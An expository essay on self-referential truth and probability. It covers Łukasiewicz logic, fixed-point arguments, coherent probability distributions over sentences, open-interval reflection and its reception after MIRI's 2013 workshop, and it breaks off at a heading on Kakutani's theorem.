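The argument proves any φ without using negation. Step 2 does use contraction, the rule that lets us infer A → B from A → (A → B).

Contraction fails in Łukasiewicz logic. If φ is completely false, C has the value 1/2, and so does C → φ. But C → (C → φ) has the value 1, because its two sides are equally true. Step 2 therefore goes from a completely true premise to a half-true conclusion.

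The usual refutation of the liar sentence also depends on contraction. One assumes L and infers ¬L, then uses L a second time to contradict ¬L. Terui (2026) shows in *On the Consistency of Naive Set Theories over Substructural and Fuzzy Logics* that a basic logic without contraction stays consistent when every self-referential equation of this kind must have a solution. Łukasiewicz logic is stronger but is still consistent with all the equations. Terui also proves that Łukasiewicz logic is maximal, so adding any logical principle that does not already follow from it would bring back a contradiction.

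Smith notes that anyone who rejects contraction must either stop using an assumption more than once or give up the rule that deducing B from the assumption A establishes "if A then B". Mathematicians routinely reuse assumptions and rely on this rule, so losing either would be a serious restriction.

### Why a solution always exists without quantifiers

The examples above each had a solution, but several sentences may refer to one another in complicated ways. For any finite number of such sentences, a solution follows from the fixed-point theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved around 1910. It states that every continuous function from an n-dimensional cube to itself maps at least one point to itself. This is easy to see in one dimension, because an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal.

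Suppose φ₁, …, φₙ are quantifier-free sentences that refer only to the truth of sentences on the list.

1. Guess a value for each of "φ₁ is true", …, "φₙ is true". The guesses are n numbers between 0 and 1, so together they are a point in the n-dimensional cube.
2. Use the rules for the connectives to work out the values that φ₁, …, φₙ would then have. This gives another point in the cube.
3. The function from the first point to the second is continuous, because 1 − x, min(1, 1 − x + y), minimum and maximum are all continuous. By Brouwer's theorem some guess reproduces itself, and for that guess each φᵢ has the same value as "φᵢ is true".

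Other many-valued logics do not have this property. In Gödel logic, for example, "not φ" has the value 1 if φ has the value 0, and otherwise has the value 0. The liar then has no value, because if its value were 0, it would also have to be 1, and if its value were positive, it would also have to be 0. According to Terui, Łukasiewicz logic is the only one of the infinitely many standard fuzzy logics in which every connective is continuous.

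A compactness argument extends the result to all quantifier-free sentences at once. If the sentences are listed in order, then for each k some assignment of values solves the first k equations. This sequence of assignments has a subsequence in which the value of the first sentence converges, which has a further subsequence in which the value of the second also converges, and so on for every sentence. The limits solve all the equations because each equation involves only finitely many values and continuous functions.

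As Smith reports it, Field proved that a truth predicate can be added to a quantifier-free language with names for its own sentences so that every sentence has the same value as the statement that it is true. Sentences without "true" keep their classical values. In *Saving Truth from Paradox*, Field called this theory in some ways the most successful considered up to that point in the book.

### Where quantifiers break the argument

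The limit argument fails for "for every n", because an infimum over infinitely many sentences is not continuous in the way the argument requires. For example, take a sequence of valuations of the sentences A₀, A₁, A₂, … in which the k-th valuation gives Aₖ the value 0 and every other sentence the value 1. Then "every Aₙ holds" has the value 0 in each valuation. But the value of each individual sentence eventually stays at 1, so in the limit every Aₙ has the value 1, and so does "every Aₙ holds".

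One could instead call two assignments close only if they nearly agree on all sentences at once. The infimum is then continuous, but an infinite sequence of assignments may have no convergent subsequence.

Some infinite families of sentences still have solutions. In Yablo's paradox, each sentence in an infinite list is equivalent to the claim that all the later ones are untrue, and a commenter on the essay *Infinitesimally False* points out that giving every sentence the value 1/2 works. But Restall (1995) proved in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic* that arithmetic with the T-schema is ω-inconsistent in this logic. *Infinitesimally False* therefore proposes adding infinitesimal truth values.

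### Adding the truth predicate to arithmetic

Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000), in *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, asked whether one can add a many-valued truth predicate to Peano arithmetic and keep the T-schema for every sentence, including those that contain the predicate. The resulting theory is consistent, although it is ω-inconsistent. Restall had shown that Peano arithmetic in Łukasiewicz logic proves "φ or not φ" for every arithmetical φ, so only sentences about truth can have intermediate values.

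The answer is yes, provided that induction applies only to formulas without the truth predicate. Clemens (2008) sketches the proof in *Minutes* of a logic group at the University of Connecticut. A deduction of a contradiction would use only finitely many instances of the T-schema, say those for φ₁, …, φₙ, so it is enough to satisfy these instances over the standard natural numbers. We let the truth predicate assign guessed values to these n sentences and the value 0 to every other sentence, then calculate the resulting values of φ₁, …, φₙ. Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that for some guess, the calculated values equal the guessed ones.

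The function is continuous even when the formulas contain quantifiers, which range over infinitely many numbers. All the instances of a quantified formula depend on the same n guesses. Because they have the same form, a single bound limits how fast any of them can change as the guesses change, and their infimum obeys the same bound. Any finite number of instances of the T-schema can therefore all hold at once in the ordinary numbers, so no contradiction follows from them. But the solutions for larger and larger finite sets need not converge, and Hájek and his co-authors showed that no interpretation of the predicate over the ordinary numbers satisfies the whole schema.

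They also showed that the theory becomes inconsistent if we add general laws saying that truth commutes with all the connectives, along with induction for formulas that contain the truth predicate. The T-schema already implies each particular case of these laws. For example, "¬φ is true" has the same value as "φ is not true", since both have the value of ¬φ. But the T-schema does not imply the general law that this holds for all sentences.

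The proof uses a second kind of "or", whose value is the sum of the values of its two parts, or 1 if the sum is larger. With this "or", "if φ then ψ" is the same as "¬φ or ψ". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "for some number z, the sentence made of z copies of ¬λ, joined by this 'or', is true".

- The theory proves λ. By its definition, λ implies that for some z, z copies are true. Łukasiewicz logic allows one to move the quantifier to the front, so there is a z such that if λ, then z copies are true. This conditional has the form "¬λ or z copies are true". By the general laws, it means that z + 1 copies are true, and this implies λ.
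- The theory also proves ¬λ. Since it proves λ, it proves that one copy of ¬λ is not true. By the general laws, if z copies are not true, then z + 1 copies are not true either. By induction, no number of copies is true, which is the negation of λ.

Smith points out that keeping the truth predicate out of induction would avoid the contradiction, but thinks the ω-inconsistency is bad enough on its own. By contrast, the Friedman-Sheard theory, FS, keeps the general laws and full induction but weakens the T-schema.

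A similar project in set theory is older. The principle that every property determines a set leads to Russell's paradox, in which the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it is not. In Łukasiewicz logic, the statement that this set is a member of itself can have the value 1/2. Thoralf Skolem conjectured in 1957 that the principle is consistent in the infinite-valued logic, and White (1979) published a proof in *The Consistency of the Axiom of Comprehension in the Infinite-Valued Predicate Logic*. Terui later found a gap in the proof, and in 2026 described the question as still open. Terui's own consistency proof, which uses Brouwer's theorem, covers only a version with a restricted rule for "for every".

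### No operator for "completely true"

Unlike Kripke's language, this one can partly describe the liar's status. The sentence L ↔ ¬L has the value 1 exactly when L has the value 1/2, so one can assert it as completely true. But no sentence in the language can express that L is not completely true as a claim that is always either completely true or completely false.

Suppose there were an operator D such that Dφ has the value 1 if φ has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. The diagonal lemma would give a sentence M equivalent to "M is not completely true". If M had the value 1, it would have to have the value 0, and if it had any lower value, it would have to have the value 1. Brouwer's theorem does not apply, because D jumps from 0 to 1 and so is not continuous. An operator for "has the value 0" also leads to a contradiction. A predicate for "undefined" would cause a similar problem in Kripke's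 construction, by breaking monotonicity.

The language does contain continuous approximations to D. For any n, it can express an operator that stays at 0 until the value of φ reaches 1 − 1/n and then rises linearly to 1. The corresponding liar sentence has the value n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the operator gets steeper, but 1 is not a solution for D itself. In the discussion below *Infinitesimally False*, a co-author accepts the restriction to continuous operators as a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories require.

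## Probabilities over sentences, and why exact self-knowledge is inconsistent

Łukasiewicz logic keeps the full T-schema but gives up contraction, which mathematicians use constantly. Christiano and his co-authors kept classical logic, so each sentence is either true or false in any given model. A sentence's probability is the total weight of the models in which it is true.

### Coherent distributions

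Let P be a function that assigns a number P(φ) to each sentence φ of a language. P is a coherent distribution if there is a probability measure μ over complete consistent theories such that P(φ) is the total weight μ gives to the theories containing φ. A complete consistent theory contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation, but never both. The 2013 draft defines μ over models instead, but this makes no difference, because P(φ) depends only on which sentences are true in each model.

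According to Nate Soares's *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, the draft characterises coherence by three axioms.

- For all φ and ψ, P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).
- If φ is a tautology, P(φ) = 1.
- If φ is a contradiction, P(φ) = 0.

P(φ and ψ) = P(ψ and φ) does not follow from these axioms, and readers of the walkthrough who tried to derive it could not. Take a coherent P and two atomic sentences A and B such that "A and B" has positive probability. Halve the value of every sentence whose leftmost conjunct is A. The first axiom still holds, because φ, "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" all have the same leftmost conjunct. The other two hold because no tautology has A as a conjunct and half of 0 is 0. But "A and B" now has half the probability of "B and A".

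The simplest repair is to add an axiom that logically equivalent sentences have equal probability. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) also lists this property. The axiom about contradictions is then redundant. If φ is a contradiction, "φ and φ" and "φ and not φ" are both equivalent to φ, so the first axiom gives P(φ) = P(φ) + P(φ), which means P(φ) = 0.

Readers also found that reversing one conjunction in the first axiom is enough. The axiom becomes P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(not ψ and φ). If φ is equivalent to "not ψ", then "φ and ψ" and "not φ and not ψ" are contradictions, so by the new axiom P(φ) and P(not ψ) both equal P(not ψ and φ). Any two equivalent sentences φ and χ are both equivalent to "not not φ", so they have the same probability. Both repairs also require that P is never negative. Otherwise a sentence could have probability 2 and its negation −1.

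*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) uses a tidier definition, relative to a theory T such as Peano arithmetic. All probabilities lie between 0 and 1, every theorem of T has probability 1, and if T proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ). Equivalent sentences therefore have equal probability, because if T proves that φ and χ are equivalent, then P(φ) + P(not χ) and P(χ) + P(not χ) both equal 1.

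Coherence is a demanding condition. Peano arithmetic proves the correct output of every computation that halts, so a distribution coherent relative to it must give all these outputs probability 1, however long the computations take. No program can compute such a distribution. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach by thinking forever.

### Building a theory at random

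The repaired axioms guarantee that the measure μ exists, a result that Garrabrant and colleagues credit to Haim Gaifman's 1964 work. The draft proves it with a procedure that builds a complete theory at random. The procedure lists all the sentences of the language in some order and starts with an empty theory.

1. Find the next sentence φ on the list that the theory so far neither proves nor refutes.
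2. Add φ with probability P(φ and S)/P(S), where S is the conjunction of everything added so far. Otherwise add "not φ". (For the first sentence, the probability is just P(φ).)
3. Continue forever, and collect everything added along the way.

The resulting theory is complete because the procedure reaches every sentence. It is consistent because any contradiction would follow from finitely many of its sentences, and the procedure never adds a sentence that the earlier ones refute.

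For example, suppose P gives φ probability 0.6, ψ probability 0.5, and "φ and ψ" probability 0.4. The procedure first adds φ with probability 0.6. If it has added φ, it adds ψ with probability 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If it has added "not φ", it adds ψ with probability 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. The overall probability that it adds ψ to the theory is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.5, which is P(ψ).

The same holds for every sentence φ. By the first axiom, the conditional probability of φ after the next step equals, on average, its current value, so these probabilities form a martingale. Once the procedure has settled φ, the conditional probability is 1 if the theory contains φ and 0 if it does not, so its average is the chance that the theory contains φ. Since the average stays the same at every step, this chance equals the starting value, P(φ). The chances of the finite stages determine a measure over the finished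 theories, just as the probabilities of finite runs of coin tosses determine a measure over infinite sequences of tosses.

### The function P and the symbol P

So far the language has not needed a way to discuss probability. We now add a new symbol P to it, assuming that it already has names for the rational numbers. The symbol is meant to stand for the function P but is distinct from it, so the follow-up post *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* prints the two differently. Here the corner quotes distinguish them. P(φ) is a number, while P(⌜φ⌝) < 1 is a sentence of the extended language and has its own probability.

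Nothing yet requires the symbol to represent the function. A coherent distribution can have P(φ) = 1 and still give probability 0 to the sentence P(⌜φ⌝) = 1, because the symbol may represent some other function in the theories the distribution puts weight on. Soares describes such a distribution as lying about itself.

The obvious remedy is exact reflection. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

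a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

The condition uses intervals because P(φ) may be an irrational number for which the language has no name.

No coherent distribution satisfies exact reflection. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that is provably equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. Then P(G) lies between −1 and 1, so by exact reflection the sentence −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability 1.
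2. That sentence implies P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which is equivalent to G. So P(G) = 1, contrary to the supposition.
3. Therefore P(G) = 1. This lies between −1 and 2, so the sentence −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 2 has probability 1.
4. But P(G) does not lie between −1 and 1, so by exact reflection the sentence −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1 has probability less than 1.
5. By line 3, −1 < P(⌜G⌝) has probability 1, so it must be P(⌜G⌝) < 1 that has probability less than 1. That sentence is equivalent to G, so P(G) < 1, which contradicts line 3.

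Only line 4 uses the "if" direction, which infers the actual value of P(φ) from the statements to which P gives probability 1. Dropping that direction blocks this argument but does not restore consistency if the intervals include their endpoints. The one-way condition is then that if a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b, then P(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) = 1. Let p be a rational number with 0 < p ≤ 1, and let G now be a probabilistic liar equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < p.

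| Case | An interval containing P(G) | Sentence that must have probability 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(G) > p | from c to 1, for some rational c > p | P(⌜G⌝) ≥ c | P(G) = 0 |
| P(G) < p | from 0 to c, for some rational c < p | P(⌜G⌝) ≤ c | P(G) = 1 |
| P(G) = p | from p to p | P(⌜G⌝) = p | P(G) = 0 |

Every case leads to a contradiction. The first two would do so even with open intervals, so P(G) has to be p under any version of the condition. The contradiction in the last row needs an interval that contains only p. Open-interval reflection, which the draft adopts, allows no such interval and so avoids the contradiction. The problem arises because the claim that a number is below p switches abruptly from true to false at p, and a similar jump caused the problem with the operator D in Łukasiewicz logic.

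### Introspection and Alice's promotion

Philosophers have found the same conflict in the theory of rational belief, where P(φ) is a person's credence, or degree of belief, in φ. The natural counterpart of exact reflection is the introspection principle that if your credence in φ is at least r, you are certain that it is at least r, and if it is below r, you are certain that it is below r.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) shows that nobody whose credences obey the probability axioms and give probability 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic can satisfy this principle for every sentence. Let π be a sentence equivalent to "my credence in π is not at least 1/2". If your credence in π is at least 1/2, the principle makes you certain of that, so you are certain that π is false and your credence in it should be 0. If your credence is below 1/2, you are certain of that too,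 so your credence in π should be 1. Both cases are contradictory, and they cover every possible credence.

Ordinary situations can have the same structure as π, as Campbell-Moore shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion. Her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence, and she is bad at acting, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. Suppose Alice knows all this and knows her own credences. If she is 70% confident of promotion, she can work out that she will not get it, and if she is 20% confident, she can work out that she will.

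Campbell-Moore also describes the opposite case, in which you will manage a handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at least 1/2. You would then be right whether you were certain of success or certain of failure, much as the truth-teller can consistently be either true or false.

Egan and Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position should refuse to believe that the promotion depends on her credence in this way. On their view, rational people never come to believe that their own opinions on some matter are reliably wrong. This reply is possible in Alice's case because the link is a fact about her boss, which she could doubt. It does not work for π, because arithmetic proves the equivalence, so rejecting it would mean doubting arithmetic.

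A speaker can also make a self-referential statement without intending to. In an example from Campbell-Moore's earlier paper, *How to express self-referential probability*, a candidate named Smith says while campaigning that he does not have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says that day. If Smith wins, his remark was partly about itself, although he could not have known this when he made it. The example is similar to Kripke's Watergate example, with credence in place of truth.

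### Certainty alone is enough

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024), in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, derive a contradiction from a much weaker introspection principle: if φ has probability 1, then "φ has probability 1" also has probability 1. They add this principle as an axiom to a basic theory of probability in which one may infer from any theorem that it has probability 1. Let G again be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1.

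1. The theory proves "if G has probability 1, then not G", so it also proves that this conditional has probability 1.
2. Hence, if "G has probability 1" has probability 1, so does "not G".
3. By introspection, if G has probability 1, then so does "G has probability 1".
4. Putting these together, if G has probability 1, then so does "not G". But the probabilities of G and "not G" add up to 1, so G does not have probability 1.
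5. This conclusion is equivalent to G. The theory has therefore proved G, and it follows that G has probability 1, which contradicts line 4.

The argument doesn't use probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so making introspection less precise about values like 1/2 isn't enough to avoid the inconsistency. Cieśliński and colleagues also checked three related principles.

| Principle | Can one add it consistently? |
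| --- | --- |
| If φ is certain, it is certain that φ is certain | no |
| If φ is not certain, it is certain that φ is not certain | no |
| If it is certain that φ is not certain, then φ is not certain | no |
| If it is certain that φ is certain, then φ is certain | yes |

They note that their proof does not rule out a distribution that satisfies the principle in the first row without giving probability 1 to the statement that it does. The proof treats introspection as an axiom, so the consequences of introspection also get probability 1, and line 5 depends on this. If introspection holds for P but is not an axiom, the argument stops at line 4 and shows only that P(G) < 1, which is not a contradiction.

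### Operators and levels

All these arguments need a sentence about its own probability, and there are two standard ways to keep such sentences out of the language.

One is a hierarchy like Tarski's, with a separate symbol for the probabilities of each level's sentences. This allows probabilities of probabilities, as in a forecast that Campbell-Moore takes from Gaifman, in which the chance of rain tomorrow is now 60%, but there is a 70% chance that later this evening it will be 80%. No symbol applies to sentences that contain it, so π does not exist. The drawback is that a person has a separate kind of credence for each level instead of a single kind. Kripke's complaint about truth applies here too, since people do not speak or think of credence this way.

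The other is to treat probability as an operator, as many economists and computer scientists do. An operator attaches to a sentence itself, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's code, as a predicate does. It turns a sentence φ into the longer sentence "the probability of φ is at least 1/2". Since φ is a proper part of the result, no sentence formed this way can be about itself. The diagonal lemma can't produce a self-referential sentence here either, because it needs a formula F(x) in which x can stand for the code of any sentence.

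But without such a variable, one cannot generalise over sentences. One can still state the law that all tautologies have probability 1 as an infinite list of axioms, one for each tautology. No such list can replace "Annie is certain that Billy has some credence strictly between 0 and 1", because this does not specify which sentence has that credence. It is easy to write with a predicate. One could instead add variables that stand for whole sentences, but Campbell-Moore points out that, on the usual reading, these variables soon function as a truth predicate and bring back self-reference.

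Operators do not remove Alice's problem either. An operator language can describe her situation with an added axiom saying that she will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is not at least 1/2. With that axiom, introspection again conflicts with the laws of probability. The operator language lacks only the self-referential sentences that the diagonal lemma supplies automatically, so facts like those in Alice's case can still create the same pattern.

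## Reflection on open intervals

Exact reflection fails because the probability of a liar sentence can equal the very threshold that the sentence mentions. Christiano and his co-authors therefore require P to describe its own values correctly only when those values lie strictly inside an interval. Their condition is open-interval reflection. For every sentence φ of the extended language and all rational numbers a and b,

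if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

Suppose P(φ) = 0.62. Then P must give probability 1 to 0.6 < P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.7, to 0.619 < P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.621, and to the corresponding sentence for any other open rational interval containing 0.62, however narrow. But P does not have to give probability 1 to P(⌜φ⌝) = 0.62, and the condition does not apply to an interval that has 0.62 as an endpoint.

The arrow points only one way, from the actual value of P(φ) to what P says about it. Its contrapositive supplies most of the other direction:

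if P(a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b) > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

To derive this, suppose P(φ) is less than a. Then P(φ) lies between −1 and a, so by reflection the sentence −1 < P(⌜φ⌝) < a has probability 1. The sentence a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b is incompatible with it and so has probability 0. If P(φ) is greater than b, the same argument works with the interval from b to 2.

Abram Demski found it strange that any positive probability is enough here. A person might be 40% sure that their confidence in φ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and 60% sure that it is between 0.7 and 0.8. P cannot split its probability this way, because its probability for φ would then have to lie in both ranges. Its uncertainty about its own values is smaller than any positive rational number.

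### A liar with threshold 0.3

Yudkowsky announced the result on the forum LessWrong in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, using the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The formal version is a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

G is a probabilistic liar sentence with threshold 0.3, so P(G) must equal 0.3. Any lower value would force P(G) = 1, and any higher value would force P(G) = 0. Reflection on closed intervals also rules out 0.3, but reflection on open intervals allows it, and the remaining values are consistent with one another.

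| Sentence | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| G | 0.3 |
| P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(⌜G⌝) ≥ 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.29 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.31 | 1 |
| 0.2999 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3001 | 1 |
| 0.29 < P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(⌜G⌝) ≤ 0.29 | 0 |

The second row follows from the first because the two sentences are equivalent, and the third row is the negation of the second. The fourth and fifth rows are direct instances of reflection. In the sixth row, 0.3 is an endpoint of the interval, so reflection does not apply and the probability can be strictly between 0 and 1.

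In models with a total weight of 0.3, P(⌜G⌝) is therefore less than 0.3 but greater than 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on, which is possible only if the models contain infinitesimal numbers. The other 0.7 is the probability that P(⌜G⌝) is at least 0.3. Yudkowsky describes it as the chance of being a tiny bit over 0.3, but the argument does not establish how much of it is the probability that P(⌜G⌝) equals 0.3 exactly.

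The same reasoning gives Alice a consistent state of mind about her promotion, which she will get if and only if her credence in it is below 1/2. Her credence is exactly 1/2. She is certain that it is within a millionth of 1/2, and she is 50% confident that it is below 1/2.

### Threshold 1

Let G be the sentence that refuted exact reflection, which is equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. The first half of that refutation uses only the direction that open-interval reflection keeps, so it still shows that P(G) = 1. Reflection now requires P to give probability 1 to sentences such as 0.999 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1.001, which are compatible with G.

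But since P gives G probability 1, it also gives probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 1, which is false of the actual function, although the error is infinitesimal. This is more awkward than the case of 0.3, where P merely left open which side of the threshold its value lay on. The example also violates the introspection principle that Cieśliński and colleagues showed to be inconsistent as an axiom.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried that the formal system might also be able to prove P(⌜G⌝) = 1, as we just did. It would then refute G, and a refutable sentence would have probability 1. Benja Fallenstein, who also worked on these problems, replied that the system cannot prove this. Its axioms are those of the original theory plus, for each sentence φ, the individual statements a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b for intervals that contain P(φ). P gives probability 1 to all of these axioms and so to everything they imply.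 If they implied P(⌜G⌝) = 1, then "not G" would have probability 1, but it has probability 0. Our proof that P(G) = 1 used reflection as a general law about P, which is not among the system's axioms.

### Truth-tellers

The liar sentences each have only one possible probability. A truth-teller has several. Let H be equivalent to P(⌜H⌝) ≥ 0.5.

| Case | Sentence that must have probability 1 | Result |
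| --- | --- | --- |
| P(H) > 0.5 | P(⌜H⌝) > 0.5 | P(H) = 1 |
| P(H) < 0.5 | P(⌜H⌝) < 0.5 | P(H) = 0 |
| P(H) = 0.5 | only intervals around 0.5 | no contradiction |

So P(H) must be 0, 0.5 or 1. The post *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* gets the corresponding list for a truth-teller with any threshold a strictly between 0 and 1, and finds no obvious way to narrow it down. Reflection and coherence cannot narrow the list for H, because the fixed-point argument for the existence of P still works when we fix P(H) at any of the three values. Open-interval reflection therefore allows more than one distribution, but it is still more restrictive than Łukasiewicz logic, where a truth-teller can have any value from 0 to 1.

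In arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that a sentence equivalent to its own provability is always provable. The post was an attempt to find a probabilistic version of the theorem that would similarly settle truth-tellers. The attempt failed, but it explains how P can satisfy the contrapositive of reflection, a kind of self-trust, without conflicting with Löb's theorem. Let θ be any sentence, and let C be equivalent to "if P(⌜C⌝) > 0, then P(⌜θ⌝) = 1".

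1. Suppose P(C) > 0. By reflection, the sentence P(⌜C⌝) > 0 has probability 1.
2. Together with C, that sentence implies P(⌜θ⌝) = 1. So P(⌜θ⌝) = 1 is at least as probable as C, and its probability is positive.
3. By the contrapositive of reflection, P(θ) = 1.

We have shown that if P(C) > 0, then P(θ) = 1. C is the same conditional, written with the symbol for P instead of the function itself. At this point in the proof of Löb's theorem, the theory has proved its version of C and goes on to prove θ. The argument stops here because the conditional is equivalent to "P(C) is exactly 0 or P(θ) is exactly 1", and open-interval reflection never requires P to give probability 1 to a statement about an exact value. If P(θ) < 1, then P(C) = 0, even though the conditional is true of P.

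Replacing > with ≥ in the definition of C, or leaving a margin in the numbers, does not fix the argument, because step 1 requires an open condition on P(C) and continuing beyond step 3 would require a closed one.

### Probabilities are not degrees of truth

In Łukasiewicz logic, the liar and the conjunction of the liar with its negation both have the value 1/2. The probabilistic liar G with threshold 0.3 has probability 0.3 and its negation has probability 0.7, but "G and not G" has probability 0 because no model makes both true.

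The drawback of keeping classical logic is that the probabilities of two sentences no longer determine the probability of their conjunction. If φ and ψ each have probability 0.5, then "φ and ψ" can have any probability from 0 to 0.5.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked whether a cruder scheme would do as well, with probability 1 for every provable sentence, 0 for every refutable one, and 0.5 for all the rest. Another reader answered with an example from set theory. The axiom of choice and the continuum hypothesis are two statements that the standard axioms known as ZF neither prove nor refute. Consider three possibilities:

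- the axiom of choice is false;
- the axiom of choice is true and the continuum hypothesis is false;
- both are true.

ZF does not decide any of the three, so each would get probability 0.5. But they are mutually exclusive, and their probabilities would add up to 1.5. The scheme also fails for undecidable sentences equivalent to the claim that their own probability is not 0.5.

### Is this only half of the T-schema?

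Demski raised the most substantial objection in the discussion of the draft. Logicians already had consistent theories that keep capture, the direction from φ to "φ is true", and give up some of release, the opposite direction. Other theories keep release and give up some of capture. Open-interval reflection resembles capture because it goes from a fact about P to a statement to which P gives probability 1. A theory that keeps only capture tends to count too many sentences as true, and Demski thought one should judge it by how many sentences also obey release. The draft did not seem to address this. Demski even asked whether P could satisfy the condition trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b.

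Coherence rules out the trivial solution, because P cannot give probability 1 to both P(⌜φ⌝) < 0.4 and P(⌜φ⌝) > 0.4. Christiano also pointed out that the contrapositive is a form of release. Demski then proposed a more symmetrical version: P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1 implies a < P(φ) < b. Christiano replied that this is not quite right, because P(φ) may equal a or b. For example, the sentence G with threshold 1 has P(G) = 1, although P gives probability 1 to −1 < P(⌜G⌝) < 1. The premise does imply a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

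The mismatch therefore occurs only at the endpoints of intervals. P assigns probability 1 to some false strict inequalities and fails to assign it to some true non-strict ones. Demski summarizes this by saying that a ">" asserted by the system should be read as "≥". Christiano said that he would have liked exact statements too, but considered the loss modest. He compared it to programming, where he never relies on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers.

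This seems a good answer to the objection that the result merely repeats older theories. The Kripke-Feferman theory proves the liar sentence and also proves that it is not true, so capture fails completely for that sentence. Open-interval reflection applies to every sentence, with at most an infinitesimal error. The answer is weaker for statements about certainty, because "φ has probability 1" concerns an endpoint. P can assign probability 1 to the statement that φ is more than 99.9999% probable, but may be unable to assign probability 1 to the statement that φ is certain.

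Another commenter thought the draft might be settling for a weaker principle than necessary, and suggested closed intervals. The authors had tried them without success. Closed intervals cannot work for all rational endpoints, because the liar sentence with threshold 0.3 would then have no consistent probability.

### The missing prime

The second objection concerned the theorem as first printed in the draft, which required reflection only for sentences of the original language L. These sentences do not contain P, the symbol added to L to form the language L′. A commenter observed that this version is trivial and suspected that it introduced a metalanguage unnoticed.

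To see why, take any model of the original theory. Let P give probability 1 to the sentences of L that are true in it and 0 to the others, and interpret the symbol P in the model as this assignment. This P satisfies the printed condition and never takes a value between 0 and 1. But the symbol is then only a truth predicate for a language that does not contain it, which Tarski's hierarchy already provides. Liar sentences cause no trouble because they belong to L′ and the condition does not cover them.

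The mistake was typographical. The theorem should have covered every sentence of L′, and the proof already established this stronger claim. Fallenstein explained that the correction rules out the trivial solution, because the liar with threshold 0.5 can then have neither probability 0 nor 1. Any P that satisfies the corrected condition must therefore give some sentences probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

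The same commenter also complained that the theorem does not show that the function P is definable in L, which the correction does not address. The symbol for P is a new primitive, and the theorem shows only that some function fits it.

### The workshop and the reception

Christiano brought the idea to MIRI's first workshop on logic, probability and reflection, where he worked with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. They were looking for a way round Löb's theorem for AI systems that build their own successors. In Yudkowsky's account, the group spent a week proving that one version after another either could not work or would not help with that problem. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found a version that looked workable. MIRI released the draft in March 2013, and Christiano kept revising it as readers sent corrections.

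The mathematician John Baez discussed the draft on Google+ and then in a longer blog article. He thought the axiom giving contradictions probability 0 was unnecessary, and Soares wrote in his walkthrough that he had the same first impression. Commenters on LessWrong noted that Timothy Gowers, another prominent mathematician, also seemed interested. Some said they had not expected MIRI to produce notable mathematics, and one praised the result but doubted that it mattered for AI safety. Yudkowsky called the work very preliminary and stressed that the proof gives no way to compute P.

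He also mentioned early work on a set theory in which every property φ would have a set S such that "x is a member of S" is exactly as probable as φ(x), but warned that it could easily fail. That October, after further work at several MIRI workshops, Christiano presented the approach at Harvard University's logic series, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

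## The fixed-point proof that such a distribution exists

Open-interval reflection allows a consistent probability for the liar with threshold 0.3, and for each truth-teller. But P has to satisfy the condition for every sentence at once, including sentences about one another's probabilities. Christiano and his co-authors used a relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists.

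### One sentence

Let G be a sentence equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < p, where p is a rational number strictly between 0 and 1. For now, we ignore all other sentences. Let x be a candidate for the value of P(G), and suppose the symbol P describes x correctly on open intervals. G can then have the following probabilities.

| Candidate x | Possible probabilities of G | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x < p | only 1 | P(⌜G⌝) < p has probability 1 |
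| x = p | anything from 0 to 1 | every open interval around p contains numbers on both sides of p |
| x > p | only 0 | P(⌜G⌝) > p has probability 1 |

The table defines a map F that sends each number x to a set of numbers F(x). This set is {1} if x < p, the whole interval [0, 1] if x = p, and {0} if x > p. A value x for P(G) is consistent if x belongs to F(x), which makes x a fixed point of F. No x below p equals 1 and no x above p equals 0, so the only fixed point is p.

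On a unit square, the graph of F runs along the top edge from the left side to p, drops straight down to the bottom edge, and continues along it to the right. The fixed point is where the diagonal crosses the vertical segment.

### Kakutani's theorem

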